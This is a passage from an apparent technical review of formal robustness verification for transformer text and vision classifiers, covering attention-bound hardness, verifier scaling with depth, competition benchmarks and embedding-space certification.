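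The gain probably grows with depth because the error does. A plane's worst error is proportional to the product of the widths of the ranges of q and k. If loose bounds in one layer make both ranges in the next layer twice as wide as necessary, the error there is four times as large. The wider score ranges then widen the ranges of the attention weights, which are multiplied by values whose ranges are also too wide.

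Depth causes a second difficulty, which Shi and colleagues call cross-position dependency. After one layer, the vector at each position depends on every word in the text. A method like CROWN, which traces each value back to the inputs, must then keep coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues avoid much of this by computing the bounds for self-attention in a forward pass, which reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

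### When the worst case is out of reach

In the preprint *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) argues that part of the looseness is unavoidable for any fast method, and not just a sign that nobody has found the right bounds yet. Ataei studies one head at one query position and measures its output along one fixed direction, which gives a single number. The task is to compute the largest value this number can take over all allowed inputs.

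The task is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with only two tokens and fixed values. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Finding this maximum number of edges is NP-hard.

An attention head can encode a graph whose vertices are divided into two groups. The key has one entry per vertex, +1 if the vertex is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. For an edge between vertices v and w, the difference between their entries is 0 if they are in the same group, and 2 or −2 if they are not. The query has two entries per edge, one multiplying this difference and the other its negative. Each can be set to +1 or −1 to make both products positive, so each edge between the groups adds 4 to the score and every other edge adds nothing. The largest score is therefore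 four times the maximum cut, or 8 for a triangle, whose best division cuts two edges.

Each entry may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The score is linear in the key when the query is fixed, and linear in the query when the key is fixed, so it reaches its maximum at some corner of the boxes, where every entry is −1 or 1. The proof therefore needs no extra part to force the entries to these values, unlike the hardness proof for ReLU networks. After scaling, the first token has score s and value 1, and the second has score 0 and value 0, so the head outputs exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1). This output increases with s, so computing its maximum would also give the maximum cut.

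A verifier can use an upper bound instead of the exact maximum, but Ataei's second theorem limits how tight a bound it can compute efficiently. The theorem covers heads of the same kind in which the score between the two tokens ranges over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. For these heads, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut, which is known to be impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP.

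Changing a score by 1.12 changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of about three, which is not extreme. But the theorems concern the worst possible heads, and trained heads may be easier to bound. The theorems also depend on the shape of the input set. For two tokens in balls centred on zero, with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the cases of balls with more keys or with varying values.

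### Why word lists are easy for one head

The difficulty disappears if the query is fixed. Write sⱼ for the score of word j and hⱼ for its value along the chosen direction. The output is

(exp(s₁)h₁ + … + exp(sₙ)hₙ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

Maximising this directly is awkward because all the words share one denominator. Instead, pick a trial number λ and check whether the output can exceed it. Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, turns the condition into

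exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − λ) > 0.

Each term now depends on only one word, so the verifier can choose the best option for each word separately and add up the terms. The true maximum is above λ if the sum is positive and below λ if it is negative. Repeatedly halving the search interval for λ then finds the maximum to any accuracy. Ataei shows that this works for boxes and ellipsoids as well as for lists of candidates.

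With substitution lists, the query may vary too, because the verifier can try each candidate query in turn. The 20-word sentence with six choices per word has 3.7 × 10¹⁵ variants, but the method needs only six runs, each with 19 lists of six candidates. Each run uses about 20 trial values to narrow the answer down to a millionth of its possible range, so the method computes fewer than 14,000 terms in total. The result is exact, and the method also produces a sentence that attains it.

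This result covers the kind of perturbation set that matters most in text, but only for a single head that receives the words directly. Even a classifier's first layer has several heads. The sentence that maximises one head's output may not maximise another's, so adding up their separate maxima gives an upper bound that may be higher than any sentence can reach.

Both of the method's assumptions fail from the second layer on. The vector at position 5 no longer comes from a list of six, because the first layer has mixed all 20 words into it. It may take a different value for each of the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sentences. The verifier also can't choose the vectors at positions 5 and 6 separately, since every swap changes both. Enclosing each vector in a box lets the verifier treat them as independent again, but then a query and a key both vary within boxes, which is the case that Ataei proves hard. The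 layers also contain ReLUs or similar functions, and the 3-SAT construction showed that substitution lists alone do not make ReLU networks easy to verify.

### How much of the looseness comes from the softmax

Ataei concludes that the difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by the keys, not from the softmax. The proofs support this as a statement about worst-case complexity. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows that a verifier can quickly find the exact maximum of the head's output when each score has a known interval and the values are fixed. Raising a word's score increases the output if the word's value is above the current output, and lowers it otherwise. So at the maximum, the words with the highest values have their scores at the upper limit and all others have theirs at the lower limit. After sorting 20 words by value, the verifier has to check only 21 candidates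 instead of all 2²⁰ combinations of upper and lower limits.

In practice, however, better softmax bounds have helped a lot. Earlier verifiers split the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and replaced each curved step with straight lines, so the errors added up. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) encloses the whole softmax between curved bounds, then replaces each with a tangent plane. It leaves the bounds on products unchanged, so any difference in the results comes from the softmax. The table shows the share of inputs that the verifier certified, and the last column gives the best result in each row from the three versions of the new bounds.

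| Model | Size of perturbation | Earlier linear bounds | Best new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small | 5/256 | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| Handwritten digits, medium | 5/256 | 30.0% | 71.6% |
| Handwritten digits, large | 5/256 | 13.0% | 41.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.04 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.10 | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.14 | 31.8% | 34.0% |

The new softmax bounds more than doubled the certified share for the medium and large image models, so the old bounds were a major obstacle for those models. For the text classifier, the gain never exceeded 2.2 percentage points at any of the eight perturbation sizes tested. We can't determine from this experiment why text gained so little, because Wei and colleagues had trained the digit models to resist attacks and the models differ in other ways too. The experiment also included only one text model, which had an accuracy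 of 74%.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also report higher certified shares, again on image models. They prove that no sound method can improve on their bound if its only information about the scores is their intervals. Any tighter bound must therefore use relations that the intervals leave out, either among the scores or between the scores and the values.

Ignoring the relation between a word's score and its value can make a bound much too loose. Suppose a head attends to two words. One is fixed, with score 0 and value 0. The other can be either of two candidates, the first with score 1 and value 1, and the second with score −1 and value 2. The first candidate gets a weight of 0.73 and produces an output of 0.73, while the second gets a weight of 0.27 and produces 0.54. A verifier that keeps separate intervals for scores and values must allow for a score of 1 together with a value of 2, which gives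 1.46. This is twice the true maximum, even though the softmax step is exact.

Ataei's own method keeps track of this link. It puts the attention weights, the changes to the tokens, and their products into one large matrix and optimises over them jointly in a semidefinite program (a convex optimisation problem over matrices). The softmax still causes some error, because the method must bound the exponential from above with a straight line. In an example that Ataei constructs to show that his accuracy guarantee cannot be improved, this line causes the whole gap.

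### How loose the bounds are in GPT-2

Ataei measured the looseness on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. He let each token's vector move within a ball around its original value, rather than replacing words. He placed the balls after layer normalisation, directly at the input of the head, so the normalisation step adds nothing to the measured error. A radius of 0.01 means a vector can move by up to 1% of its length.

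The table gives the median distance between the computed bound and the true maximum, divided by the output's true range. A value of 1 means the bound overshoots by the entire range. Ataei computed the true maximum exactly for the rows with a fixed query. For the other rows he used the largest value a search found, so those figures may be slightly too high. All rows use a query position with only five tokens to attend to.

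| Tokens that vary | Radius | IBP | CROWN | Ataei's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except the query | 0.002 | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| All except the query | 0.01 | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.022 |
| All | 0.002 | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.019 |
| All | 0.01 | 19.2 | 2.17 | 0.098 |

IBP is useless here even at the smallest radius. CROWN works well with a fixed query, but at a radius of 0.01 its error is 19 times as large when the query moves too. Part of the increase comes from the scores, whose range more than doubles when the query moves. With the same wider range, the error of Ataei's method grows by a factor of only about 4.5. CROWN's bounds are this loose even with the improved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues.

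Tuning the slopes of CROWN's lines and planes made little difference. The tuned version, α-CROWN, still had a gap of 1.72 in the last row, and up to 500 rounds of further optimisation barely changed the result. Liu and colleagues also found near-zero gains on models with one layer.

Trained heads are very sensitive. At a radius of 0.01, the computed upper limit for at least one attention weight is typically about 14 times the lower limit. The scores then move by at least as much as in the theorem that rules out accurate fast bounds. That theorem does not explain these numbers, however, because it is about boxes and the experiment uses balls.

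### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Ataei explains the looseness of CROWN differently, and the explanation also covers layer normalisation. Take a vector with 768 equal entries, the length of the token vectors in GPT-2 small, and let it move by a distance of at most ρ. The variance of its entries is the average of their squared deviations from the mean. These squares sum to at most ρ², so the variance is at most ρ²/768. A verifier that bounds each square separately has to allow almost ρ² for every one of them, so its bound on the variance is 767 times the true maximum.

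Throughout a transformer, each curved operation likewise gets its own plane, which must allow for the worst corner of that operation's box. No single input reaches all of these corners at once, but the verifier adds up the errors as if one did. Ataei proves that for a single layer of operations, this excess has a minimum size that does not depend on the slopes of the planes. The excess affects only the curved part of the network's response, because the linear parts of different operations can still cancel.

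To measure the excess, he let one token vary at the input of a whole GPT-2 layer by at most 0.2% of its length. He subtracted the best linear approximation of the layer and ran CROWN on the remainder, as seen by a head in the next layer. The theory predicted that the bounds on this remainder would be too large by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as predicted. The predicted and measured looseness also had almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98. The remainder is a small part of the response at such radii, so a factor of 140 on it does not make the whole bound 140 times too large. But the remainder grows with the square of the radius, while the linear part grows only in proportion to the radius.

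Between 79% and 92% of the predicted excess in these measurements came from the activation function in the feed-forward part of the layer and the products of weights and values, which qualifies the claim that the product of queries and keys is the main problem. The query-key product makes the exact problem hard in theory, but a verifier for a trained model loses precision in several places.

Ataei's joint optimisation avoids much of the excess within a head, but it is much slower than CROWN. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for one head, one prompt and one radius. The joint method takes a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with 13. It handles one head at a time, and Ataei leaves extending it to several layers as an open problem.

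## How large a transformer can be verified without sampling?

Ataei's tight bounds cover one attention head at a time. Verifiers for whole classifiers use lines and planes that take less computation and can be passed through every layer. In 2020 Shi and colleagues verified text transformers with up to three layers this way, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues reached six. The standard version of BERT has twelve. The number of layers alone is a poor measure of what these verifiers can do, because both papers prove robustness only to small changes in one or two word embeddings, and the changes they can cover get smaller as layers are added.

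### Up to three layers

Shi and colleagues trained their models from scratch on SST and on Yelp, a collection of reviews labelled positive or negative. Each layer had four attention heads, token vectors of 256 numbers and a feed-forward part with 512 hidden neurons. In the main experiment, an attacker can move one word's embedding anywhere within an ε-ball while the other words stay fixed. The certified radius is the largest ε at which the verifier can still prove that the answer never changes.

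To judge how tight these radii are, Shi and colleagues also tried every other word in the vocabulary at the same position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The true radius cannot exceed this distance, because any larger ball contains that word. It can be smaller, because a closer vector that belongs to no word may also change the label.

The table gives averages over ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words. Distances are ordinary straight-line distances (the ℓ₂ norm).

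| Data and layers | Radius, IBP | Radius, Shi and colleagues | Nearest harmful word | Certified share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
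| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius IBP can certify by a factor of 300 to 1,400. With linear bounds the radius shrinks much less, but on Yelp it still falls to about a seventh between one layer and three. The nearest harmful word stays about equally far away, so the drop probably comes mostly from looser bounds rather than more fragile models, although the deeper models could have harmful vectors nearby that match no word.

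Shi and colleagues call the gap reasonable, because for feed-forward networks the upper limits were also about ten times the certified radii. The gap is somewhat larger for the three-layer Yelp model, at a factor of 15. They did not attempt pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

The results depend on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes to all entries of the embedding, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest one. For the three-layer Yelp model, the certified share is 2% under ℓ₁ and 3% under ℓ∞. Radii are not directly comparable across norms. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.006 lets all 256 entries change by 0.006 at once, which moves the vector by up to 0.096 in ordinary (ℓ₂) distance, more than the ℓ₂ radius of 0.072.

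When two words can move instead of one, the certified ℓ₂ radius falls by about half, to 0.035 for the three-layer Yelp model and 0.083 for the three-layer SST model. The comparison is rough because the sentences in the two-word test had at most 16 words. A linear bound adds the effects of the two words, so each can move only about half as far. By the same reasoning, if all 20 words of a sentence could move, each would get roughly a twentieth of the single-word radius.

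### Six layers and a compressed BERT

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT, their method of blending two planes, on transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and a width of 512. They also tested it on TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers, 12 heads and token vectors of 312 numbers. They used a separate model of each kind for SST and Yelp, ten in all. Accuracy was between 81% and 83% on SST and between 91% and 92% on Yelp.

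Each model had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in total. In every task, the attacker perturbs a single word by at most ε in the ℓ₁ norm. The program starts at ε = 0.01 and doubles it until the proof fails, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last success and the first failure. The baseline is the verifier of Shi and colleagues.

The gains reported earlier, 3.6 times the baseline's radius for the optimiser and 1.8 times for the simple rule, are the best cases at six layers. For TinyBERT, the best case was about 2.7 times the baseline's radius. The rule sometimes did worse than the baseline, on the six-layer Yelp model and on both versions of TinyBERT. The optimiser did worse on only one task out of 1,400.

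Even in the best case, the certified radius would fall far short of the nearest harmful word. On the three-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the baseline's certified radius was 2% of the ℓ₁ distance to that word. Multiplying the radius by 3.6 would raise this share to 7%. This calculation only illustrates the scale of the improvement, because the 3.6 factor comes from a different model.

Liu and colleagues found much smaller gains in a smaller experiment. They fixed the radius for a three-layer SST model and compared lower bounds on the margin between the two classes. The optimiser raised the bound by 0.5% on average. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.2%, and the two methods together raised it by 1.6%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the methods correct separate errors. The gains may be small because the optimiser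 ran for only 100 steps, or because the chosen radius left little error to remove.

Running the optimiser longer can help on individual tasks. In one example on Yelp, it started from random slopes and found a proof after about 100 steps, but needed about 600 to improve on the baseline's bound. In another, the baseline failed to prove the property, but the optimiser proved it after about 800 steps.

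The table gives the average time per task on SST, using two NVIDIA A6000 GPUs.

| Model | Baseline | Simple rule | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 0.26 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Liu and colleagues argue that the optimiser should scale to more complex models because its running time stays between 34 and 97 times the baseline's, whatever the depth. But the baseline takes 190 times as long for six layers as for one. On Yelp, the optimiser takes an average of 673 seconds to check one word in a review with the six-layer model, so checking one word in each of the 38,000 test reviews would take about 296 days.

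### Other ways to follow a set through the layers

Some verifiers describe the possible values with a zonotope instead of upper and lower planes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the earlier example, where y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, adding the two expressions cancels x₂ and gives exactly 2x₁, whereas IBP gave a range twice as wide.

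Products also loosen the bounds. The product y₁y₂ equals x₁² − x₂², which is not a sum of multiples of the unknowns. The verifier can replace the product with a new unknown between −1 and 1, but this loses the product's connection to x₁ and x₂. Each replacement adds an unknown, so the verifier must eventually merge some, which loosens the bounds further.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Bonaert and colleagues, whose verifier DeepT uses multi-norm zonotopes. The unknowns of an ordinary zonotope vary independently, so it cannot describe a round (ℓ₂) ball exactly. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around such a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A multi-norm zonotope can avoid this error at the input because it can limit the unknowns jointly. Bonaert and colleagues also tested DeepT on synonym swaps, which it can handle because a box around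 the words on a substitution list is a zonotope.

Depth remains a problem with zonotopes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests of whether findings about a synthetic four-layer transformer's inner workings at one input also hold for all nearby inputs. When the verifier passed sets of the zonotope family through the model layer by layer with ε = 0.005, it certified only 5 of 40 queries (12.5%) about the third layer and none about the fourth. At ε = 0.01, it certified none about either layer.

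An alternative in the same paper recovered all these cases. It approximates all the earlier layers by one linear function around the input and adds a term for the remaining error, which it estimates from 30 randomly altered inputs. The largest error in a sample can be smaller than the true maximum, so the results are not deterministic guarantees without a separate bound on the error.

Some transformers can be verified exactly if one changes the model. Liu and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Liao and colleagues for transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise linear replacement for softmax. The products in attention remain, so the solver has to handle quadratic constraints as well as either-or choices. The method scales less well than approximate bounds.

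### What longer sentences cost

With self-attention, CROWN's backward pass has to keep a matrix of coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues calculate that this requires on the order of m²n² matrices for a sentence of n words and a network of m steps.

A forward pass instead describes each new value directly in terms of the embeddings that can change. It needs on the order of mn matrices but produces looser bounds. Shi and colleagues use it only for self-attention, so they need on the order of m²n matrices in total.

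They compared the three approaches on models with a quarter of the usual width, using an older NVIDIA TITAN X GPU. On Yelp with the ℓ₂ norm, the forward pass alone certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds. The backward pass alone certified 0.947 but took 140 seconds. The combination certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, about five times faster than the backward pass with almost no loss of precision.

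This saving depends on the attacker changing only a few words, as Shi and colleagues assume, because the forward pass keeps coefficients for every embedding that can change. In a 32-word sentence, an attention head has 1,024 scores. If only one word can change and its embedding has 256 numbers, each score has an upper and a lower linear bound with 256 coefficients each. At four bytes per coefficient, the bounds for one head take up about 2 MB.

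In a 200-word review where every word can change, the same head has 40,000 scores, and each bound has 51,200 coefficients. Storing the coefficients for this one head takes about 16 GB. A program can save memory by handling one position at a time, but it still has to compute about 7,800 times as many coefficients as for the short sentence. IBP describes the same review's input with 51,200 intervals, which is why Jia and colleagues could certify small networks against changes to every word.

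### Why more GPUs do not tighten the bounds

Memory limits verification even when time does not. The verifier has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds. If it tunes the slopes of its lines, as α-CROWN does, it has to store those too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin studied how to divide the load between two GPUs, testing mostly fully connected and convolutional networks, along with one small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens.

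One option is to split only the weights between two GPUs. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, and the two assemble the full matrix just before it is used. On wide fully connected networks, this lowered the peak memory per GPU by 34% to 39%. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, because each GPU performs the same arithmetic as it would alone.

Splitting the calculations as well saves more memory. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But in deeper networks, the GPUs would then have to exchange data at every step to compute the bounds of intermediate layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin avoided this by using IBP for those layers, which loosened the bounds by up to 792, as described earlier.

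The bounds therefore stayed the same or became looser. Their tightness depends on the lines and planes that the verifier chooses, while the hardware determines whether the calculation fits in memory and how long it takes. More hardware can still help indirectly. A complete verifier can split a hard query into many cases, for instance by fixing whether a ReLU is active, and compute tighter bounds for each. With more GPUs, it could work through more cases before time runs out.

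The slopes then become the main obstacle, because every case has its own set. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes for a batch of 4,096 cases took up about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights saved no measurable memory and added 4 MB of overhead. The vision transformer had two layers, about 75,000 parameters and 0.3 MB of weights, but its run peaked at 1,020 MB on each GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes between GPUs as the next step. They did not test more than two GPUs.

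For text transformers, the number of slopes also grows with the square of the sentence length. A six-layer model of width 512 multiplies about 3.1 million pairs of query and key entries for a 32-word sentence and 123 million for a 200-word review. BuFFeT's optimiser tunes slopes for each of these products, even if only one word can change.

### What the verification competition tests

Researchers usually choose their own models and test sentences, so the annual competition VNN-COMP provides a more independent comparison. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost, and participants fix their settings before the final test sets become public (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

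*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In the competition, a tool earns ten points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

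The text benchmark, safeNLP, dates from 2024 and contains 1,080 queries. Its sentences come from two datasets, one of questions to a chatbot about whether it is human and one of medical questions. A pretrained transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs then classifies the vector. The tools verify only this last network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the transformer. They have 20 seconds to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the vectors of several rewordings.

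A 2023 benchmark includes two vision transformers, which use self-attention to classify small colour photographs. One has two layers and the other three, with three heads in each layer, and they have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One divides the image into 4 patches and the other into 16, so their sequences are shorter than most sentences. An attacker can change every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range, whereas in the tests by Liu and colleagues an attacker could not change the whole input.

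The designers made these models shallow and narrow because larger ones would be too hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed averages after training and so avoids dividing by an uncertain number. The benchmark has 100 queries per model, each with a 100-second limit. It leaves out images for which a strong attack finds a counterexample and those that a method like CROWN verifies easily. A tool's success rate on the benchmark therefore does not measure the share of ordinary images that the tool could certify.

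All 13 tools entered safeNLP in 2026, but only eight entered the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN came first overall, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It combines tuned linear bounds with case-splitting, and can split the ranges of curved operations such as those in attention. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and also supports transformers, came third.

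These rankings don't show how well the tools handle transformers, because the final score weights every benchmark equally. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others are scored in proportion. A tool that solved 10 of the 200 vision transformer queries would receive 100 points if no other tool solved more.

A positive answer in the competition is not always a proof either. NNV, which placed fifth, can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which placed twelfth, reports a property as proved if its search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound.

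The winning tool is built on auto_LiRPA, a software library that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Earlier verifiers needed hand-written rules for each network design. This library represents the network as a graph of basic operations and derives the bounds automatically, so it can handle transformers as well as convolutional networks.

Certified training can also use such bounds. One of the two vision transformers was trained partly on an IBP loss, but with a weight of only 0.01, compared with the 0.8 that Jia and colleagues used on IMDB. It was therefore trained mostly on ordinary attacks, and does not show that a transformer can learn well under a strong IBP penalty.

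### How far parameter counts can be compared

Casadio and colleagues report in their survey of text verification that deterministic methods had scaled to networks of 10⁴ to 10⁶ parameters, while randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic guarantees, had scaled to 10⁸ to 10⁹.

The newer experiments exceed the upper end of the deterministic range. Each layer of the largest model tested by Liu and colleagues has four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices. If all six are 512 by 512, six layers contain about 9.4 million weights. The same calculation gives about 4.6 million for TinyBERT and 1.6 million for the three-layer models of Shi and colleagues. These figures exclude the word embedding table, which the verifier does not need to bound because the attacker changes the embeddings directly.

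By this count, the standard version of BERT has about 85 million weights in its twelve layers, nine times as many as the six-layer model. The proofs for the six-layer model cover changes to only one word, so the difference in size understates the remaining gap.

The competition's image benchmarks show that parameter count is a poor guide to verification difficulty without the perturbation set. One benchmark uses a network with 138 million parameters, more than BERT, but some of its queries change only a single pixel. Another includes networks with up to 68 million parameters, some containing a vision transformer, but only five input numbers can vary. A verifier can cut a five-dimensional box into small pieces and bound each one tightly, but it cannot do this with the 3,072 pixel values in the vision transformer benchmark, even though those models are about a thousand times smaller.

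## What does a guarantee about embedding space say about sentences?

Proofs for whole transformers remain limited to small models and tiny input changes. Casadio and colleagues therefore leave their transformer sentence encoder out of the proof. As in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the verifier checks only the small classifier that sorts the encoder's vectors, so the perturbation set is a region of vectors. A proof covers any rewording whose vector is in that region, even if its length or word order differs, but it is hard to know which sentences have vectors there.

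### Most vectors belong to no sentence

A simple count gives an idea of the size of the embedding gap. The classifier of Casadio and colleagues takes vectors of 30 numbers as input. With 32 bits per number, there are about 10²⁸⁹ possible vectors, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows only about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 words. Even if every one of these texts were a proper sentence with its own vector, only about one vector in 10¹⁹⁵ would represent one of them.

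A second problem within the embedding gap is that an encoder learns only approximately to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "Are you a chump?" differs from "Are you a robot?" by one word, so their vectors may be close, although only the second question is about whether the listener is a machine.

Substitution lists avoid the first problem because the verifier starts from the allowed words and a successful proof covers every sentence the lists allow.

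A proof for an ε-ball may cover no sentence except the original. Casadio and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so a rewording lies inside their ball only if all 30 of its coordinates are within ε of the original's. If each coordinate independently had a 90% chance of being that close, all 30 would be close enough only 4% of the time. Transformer verifiers often use ε-balls around the embeddings of single words, and such a ball may contain no other word.

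The experiments used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, clearly or ambiguously, whether the listener is human. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. These questions and the medical queries form the positive classes. Casadio and colleagues placed a ball with ε = 0.005 around every positive training sentence. ERAN, an incomplete verifier, proved that an ordinarily trained classifier gives the right answer throughout 88.67% of the R-U-A-Robot balls and 97.86% of the medical ones.

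They then generated new rewordings of the positive sentences. On R-U-A-Robot, 2,821 of 144,500 rewordings (1.95%) fell inside at least one of the balls, and on the medical data, 10 of 11,209 did (0.09%). In *ANTONIO*, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) had already argued that proofs about such balls give no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy.

Because a high share of proofs can hide a lack of coverage, Casadio and colleagues report three figures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is the share of unseen rewordings that fall inside the proved regions. If V is the set of the rewordings' vectors and S₁, …, Sₗ are the proved regions, it equals

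|V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|.

Embedding error is the share of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence from the other class.

### Drawing regions around rewordings

A larger ε-ball contains more rewordings but is harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues try to improve this trade-off with semantic regions, whose shape depends on actual rewordings. Their program, ANTONIO, builds one region for each positive sentence.

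The program first generates several variants of the sentence. Character edits produce typing errors such as "Are you a robt?". Word edits delete, repeat or reorder words, change the verb, or add a negation. To change the whole sentence, the program uses Polyjuice, a language model trained to write altered versions of a sentence, or the chatbot Vicuna, which it prompts to rephrase the sentence five times.

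The encoder then converts the original sentence and its rewordings into vectors. Sentence-BERT produces 384 numbers per sentence, which ANTONIO reduces to 30 by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. This speeds up verification, but it can only bring the vectors closer together, so it may remove differences in meaning that the encoder had captured.

Next, ANTONIO encloses the vectors in the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes, as IBP does with the words on a substitution list. It rotates the data first to get a closer fit. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3) lie roughly along a diagonal, and the smallest box around them has an area of 9. Rotating them by 45 degrees lines up the diagonal with an axis and reduces the area to 6. In 30 dimensions, ANTONIO finds the rotation by singular value decomposition. It writes the data matrix as X = UΣVᵀ and replaces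 X with XV, which lines up the main directions of the data with the axes.

The classifier then trains against attacks inside the boxes. Starting from a vector x in a box, the attack repeatedly computes

x ← proj(x + γ · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the classifier's loss, ∇L its gradient, and γ the step size, which differs by coordinate because the box is wider in some directions than in others. The function proj moves x back into the box whenever a step leaves it. Training teaches the classifier to give the right answer at the vector that the attack finds. Unlike certified training, this does not bound the worst case, so it proves nothing by itself.

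Finally, a verifier checks every box. Casadio and colleagues used ERAN and Marabou, the complete verifier mentioned earlier.

They describe the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, as the ideal region, but use boxes because computing a hull in many dimensions takes too long. A hull would also exclude almost all new sentences. A sentence and its six rewordings give seven points, whose hull has at most six dimensions and therefore no volume in a space of 30 dimensions. The extra room in a box makes the proof harder, but it also allows unseen sentences to fall inside.

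### What the new regions gain

The table compares ε-balls with the semantic regions that captured the most rewordings. Those regions were built from word edits on R-U-A-Robot and from Polyjuice rewordings on the medical data. The third and fourth columns give verifiability for a classifier with ordinary training, and the fifth gives it for a classifier trained against attacks inside the same kind of region. The last column counts rewordings that fall inside any region, whether or not the verifier proved that region.

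| Data | Region | ERAN | Marabou | Marabou, after training | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | ε-ball, 0.005 | 88.67% | – | – | 1.95% |
| | ε-ball, 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 18.46% | 38.47% |
| | Word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical | ε-ball, 0.005 | 97.86% | – | – | 0.09% |
| | ε-ball, 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 62.57% | 28.49% |
| | Polyjuice | 50.09% | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

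The semantic regions are much easier to verify than the larger ε-balls. The regions from word edits have about the same average volume as those balls, and the Polyjuice regions are about 200 times larger, so size does not explain the difference. Coverage improves less, by nine percentage points on R-U-A-Robot and a quarter of a point on the medical data. The test also favours the semantic regions, because its rewordings include the same kinds of edits that determined the regions' shape.

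A single box around all positive R-U-A-Robot sentences, trimmed to exclude the negative ones, contains 50.91% of the rewordings. This is only about three percentage points more than the regions from word edits contain, although the box's volume is 19 orders of magnitude greater than the average region's. ERAN could not verify the box.

Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.67% as the coverage of verified regions, but it includes regions that were not verified. Marabou verified only 45.12% of these regions, even after training. If the verified regions capture rewordings at the same rate as the others, their coverage is about 22%. The same estimate for the medical data is 24%.

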